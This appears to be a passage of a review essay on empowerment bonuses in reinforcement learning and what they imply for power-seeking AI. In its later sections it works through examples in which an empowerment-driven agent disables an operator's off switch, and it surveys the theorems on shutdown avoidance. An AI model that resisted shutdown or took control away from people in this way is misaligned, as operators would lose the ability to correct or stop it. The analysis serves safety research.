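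Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested a simpler bonus. They trained one network to predict the agent's next observation from its current one, and another that was also given the action. The bonus was the difference between the two networks' errors, which is large when the action strongly affects the next observation. The abstract mentions four grid worlds, but the paper reports results for three. The table gives the number of steps an agent took to solve each one, averaged over ten runs. A2C is a standard actor-critic algorithm with no exploration bonus.

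| Grid world | A2C | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Locked door and key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a hidden key | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Empowerment made a large difference only in the three rooms, where curiosity was twice as fast as empowerment. With the locked door, empowerment made no significant difference. In the corridor, it beat A2C with a p-value of 0.041, but Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose their direction after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above their threshold of 0.05.

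A one-step bonus may be a poor fit when the agent sees only part of its world. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent makes two binary choices and then sees whether they differed. Together the choices determine the outcome and provide one bit of information about it, but neither provides any alone, so the one-step terms add up to zero. If the state included the first choice, the second would provide that bit and the sum would include it.

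### Tests from 2026

The closest recent test of empowerment as an aid to reward learning is Garg, Myers and colleagues' *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026). They estimated empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour and used it to guide agents that had to reach goals in mazes, push a ball or move a cube. Their measure is the mutual information between a choice among 50 learned skills and the states that follow, so it covers effects many steps ahead.

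Garg and colleagues warn that simply adding empowerment to the reward can keep an agent in highly empowered states. Belikov describes the same failure, in which an agent keeps flipping a switch that has many settings. To avoid it, Garg and colleagues gave every step of an episode credit for the highest empowerment reached anywhere in that episode, so leaving a highly empowered state didn't reduce the agent's bonus. They also reduced the bonus's weight to zero over the first half of training, which worked better than keeping it constant. Leibfried and colleagues had recommended this kind of schedule in 2019.

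The bonus improved on the base algorithm in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, each run with five seeds, and made no difference in the other four. It also helped in several tasks when Garg and colleagues added it to a method that rewards novelty. These results are encouraging, but they provide little support for EAC or ACIE because the measure, the schedule and the recorded data differ from the 2019 design.

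Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, removed the task reward. In a simplified version of Minecraft, their agent achieved 7 or 8 of 22 goals per attempt after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward. They defined empowerment over the agent's inventory, leaving out variables such as health and hunger.

When Ji and colleagues counted every variable of a simulated ant, including its joint angles, and measured information relative to the starting state, the agent obtained high mutual information from tiny movements without doing anything meaningful. EAC's bonus also covers the robot's full state and depends on the state before the action, which makes it more doubtful that the bonus measured useful control in MuJoCo, although Ji and colleagues used a different estimator over many steps.

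None of the tests from 2020, 2021 and 2026 compares its method with EAC or ACIE. No one other than the original authors appears to have published such a comparison. Later researchers have used the 2019 paper's Bellman equation more than its algorithms. Lucas and Precup, for example, modelled their own equation on it and set the weight on reward to zero.

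## What the work implies about agents that seek power

Leibfried and colleagues do not discuss safety, but their equations imply how much reward an agent with the combined objective would give up for control. The examples below are inferences from those equations, not results from the paper.

### Two doors and an off switch

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back through either. One door leads to a single cell that gives a reward of r at every step but leaves the agent no choice of where to move. The other leads to four cells with no reward, where the agent can move to any of the four at every step, including the one it is in. The single cell has a value of αr/(1 − γ) and the four cells have a value of β log 4/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers the four cells when β log 4 exceeds αr. With α = β = 1, it prefers them for any r below 1.39. An agent that maximised only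 reward would choose the single cell for any positive r.

With r = 1 and γ = 0.95, the single cell has a value of 20 and the four cells have a value of 27.7. The agent would choose the door with the reward only about once in 1,500 attempts, even though the other door never leads to any reward.

The weights in the robot experiments, α = 10 and β = 0.1, lower the threshold from 1.39 to 0.014, so the bonus would determine which door the agent chooses only if the reward was tiny. The threshold for the robots could be higher, because an agent with continuous actions can have more than log 4 nats of control at each step.

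A switched-off agent has no choices, so if it also receives no reward, its state has a value of 0. With β = 1, staying in the four cells has a value of 27.7, so if a fifth action switched the agent off for good, the agent would take it about once in a trillion steps. The goal in the noisy grid world also had a low empowerment value because the agent had no choices there.

Now suppose an operator has a 5 per cent chance of switching the agent off at each step, whatever the agent does. The value of the four cells falls from 27.7 to 13.5. If the agent could disable the switch in one step, doing so would be worth 25.0, even if it earned no bonus for that step and the operator had a 5 per cent chance of acting first. The objective contains no term for the switch or the operator, but the agent still has a reason to disable the switch because it can collect the bonus only while it is running.

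### Power as a means to other goals

An agent that wants only reward can have a similar reason to avoid shutdown, but its reason depends on where the rewards are. Turner and colleagues asked how often this happens across different reward functions. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V⋆(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over a range of possible reward functions, and V⋆(s) is the best achievable value for each one. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets just for starting in the state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

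For example, if each cell behind the two doors has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the single cell has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw. Each of the four cells has a POWER of 0.8, the average of the highest of four draws. If γ is close to 1, the best policy leads to the four cells for 80 per cent of these reward functions and to the single cell for the other 20 per cent.

The theorem does not require random rewards. If a reward function makes the single cell the best choice, swapping that cell's reward with the reward of one of the four makes the four cells the better choice. This swap pairs every arrangement of rewards that favours the single cell with a different one that favours the four, so at least as many arrangements favour the four. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

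The result applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. It also requires a symmetry, where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any given state, and shutdown is a state they can't leave, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better to stay alive than to run into a ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's real score.

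Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one of their small environments, with random rewards, one move leads to a POWER of 0.75 and another to 0.67, but the move that leads to less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time.

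In practice, the two motives lead to different behaviour depending on the goal. If the only reward is for being switched off, a reward-maximising agent switches itself off. An agent with the 2019 objective does so only if the reward outweighs the bonus it would lose. In the four-cell example with α = β = 1, that requires a reward of at least 1.39 points per step for ever.

### Whether empowerment measures control

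Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure of control than empowerment. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and doesn't account for the discount factor. In some environments it also never converges as the horizon grows, because its value alternates depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. It can also fail to reflect whether an agent's later choices are independent of its earlier ones.

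These objections concern empowerment over a fixed number of steps, and the discounted sum of one-step terms largely avoids them. It needs no horizon because the discount factor sets the weight of later steps. Its optimal values are unique, and it also counts independent choices. For example, one house might have two rooms, each with one door to a different garden, while in another house each room has doors to both gardens. In both houses, the agent can reach two rooms in one step and two gardens in two steps, so its empowerment is log 2 at both horizons. If there are no choices to make in the gardens, the discounted sum with γ = 0.95 is 0.69 nats in the first house and 1.35 in the second.

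POWER still measures reach better than the discounted sum, which gives the closed world of nine cells the same value as an endless open grid. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, POWER is 0.9 for the closed world and almost 1 for a grid of 10,000 cells.

### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like Turner and colleagues' fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, which is much stronger than the claim that power is useful.

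One of Thorstad's objections is that rearranged reward functions are a poor guide to what an actual agent will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would favour robbery, but Thorstad doesn't act on the swapped values and could not easily have ended up with them. This is a good reason not to predict an agent's behaviour from what most reward functions favour. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The objection does not apply to the 2019 objective, because the empowerment bonus is part of what the agent maximises.

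Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as setting out to disempower people. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people could not stop a dangerous agent, but not why the agent was dangerous. This objection applies to the 2019 objective too, since a preference for four cells over one implies nothing about people. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with. That may be true in general, but in the case of the operator's switch, the agent protects its own options by taking one away from a person.

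The remaining objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states are all much the same, in which case the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to its behaviour.

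An agent with the 2019 objective could not dismiss Dreamland so easily, because it counts two states as different whenever its description of the world distinguishes them. With no reward, it would prefer five sheep-counting states to the four cells, since log 5 is greater than log 4. Designers could therefore distract it with trivial choices, and it might distract itself. They could prevent this by measuring only its control over things that matter, as Ji and colleagues did when they limited empowerment to a Minecraft agent's inventory. But this would also bring the agent's motive closer to power-seeking in the ordinary sense.

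### An ideal agent and its empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi make the broader claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment and therefore seeks power for its own sake. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one by its plausibility given what has happened so far, and plans for the highest expected reward.

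*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that relies on learning instead of exhaustive planning. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions with a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will follow ζ afterwards. This action is at least as good as what ζ would have done on average, and ζ then learns to predict the improved behaviour. Catt and colleagues prove that if Self-AIXI's policy meets a technical condition, its expected reward converges to AIXI's. They conjecture that the policy does meet it, apart from some exotic cases.

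Self-AIXI's definition has no empowerment bonus. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term, with weight λ, that depends on the difference between ζ and the optimal policy π⋆. Their abstract describes it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but they also write that setting λ to zero recovers the original agent, so the term is their own addition. They then derive an equation of this form:

estimated empowerment = empowerment − divergence between π⋆ and ζ

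As the agent learns, ζ approaches π⋆ and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises its empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Closing the gap only makes the estimate accurate, as with the free function q in Leibfried and colleagues' proof, and the quantity it estimates could still be small or zero. For example, a reward-maximising agent at the two doors learns to enter the single cell and stay there. Once ζ predicts this perfectly, the divergence and the agent's empowerment are both zero.

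The derivation has other problems. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information any policy can produce, but the calculation uses the agent's own policy, which may produce much less. Hayashi and Takahashi also replace the probability of an action given its outcome with the optimal policy, which doesn't depend on the outcome. For a single step, that substitution would make the mutual information zero. Finally, Catt and colleagues prove only that the two agents' expected rewards converge. Different policies can earn the same reward, so the divergence between the agents' policies may not go to zero.

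Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more possible actions. An agent that wants only reward might be indifferent, while an agent that values empowerment prefers the region where it has more control. This narrower claim is true of agents with an empowerment bonus, so it fits the 2019 objective better than it fits AIXI.

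### Experiments with several agents and with language models

The two-door example has only one agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents pursuing empowerment in the same environment. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two simulated pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum's hinge and tried to maximise its control over that pendulum's angle.

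When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restricted the weaker agent. When the two were similar in strength, both could swing upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. Shah and colleagues programmed neither dominance nor cooperation. Each agent treated the other's actions as noise, so the stronger one restricted the weaker one without placing any value on doing so.

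They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and each agent lost control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

The pendulum experiment is the clearest demonstration that pursuing empowerment can come at another agent's expense. But it tested something very different from the 2019 objective. The agents knew the physics of their world, looked many steps ahead and received no reward, so the experiment does not show how much reward would be needed to change their behaviour.

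Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to motivate them. They measured the mutual information between an agent's action and the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visited. Simple counting fails with text because the same situation can be described in many ways, so they trained neural networks to convert the text into numerical summaries and estimate the mutual information from those.

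They tested the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The estimates correlated with the direct calculations at 0.80 to 0.94. Adding boxes or disks to make the tasks harder lowered both the agents' average reward and their empowerment relative to the maximum possible. Empowerment also correlated strongly with task performance in tests of web browsing and tool use.

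One theoretical reason to expect this is that empowerment provides a lower bound on expected reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states, because an agent that can steer its future can reach more of the rewards. But a high empowerment score is not evidence that an agent seeks power. In the text games, the prompts asked the agents to complete tasks, and nothing rewarded them for empowerment. An agent carrying out a user's instructions could have the same score as one gathering control for itself. Song and colleagues found that high-empowerment actions often mark pivotal moments in a task. This could help people decide which actions to check, but they would still need other evidence about the agent's aims.

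### Maximising human empowerment

An agent could instead try to increase a person's empowerment. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Turner and colleagues cite several studies in which agents that maximised human empowerment were helpful, and one game in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary.

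This change would weaken the agent's incentive to disable its off switch. A working switch gives the operator a choice between two outcomes, so disabling it would reduce the operator's empowerment. The agent might still resist shutdown if it expected to give the operator more options by staying on.

Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea with simulated agents. When one pendulum's agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other pendulum could reach the upright position over a much wider range of strengths than when both agents were selfish.

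In a flock of 100, every agent except the leader maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the rest. The other 99 aligned with each other and lost their freedom of direction. The agents were simulated, but an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment would likewise have no reason to protect anyone else's.
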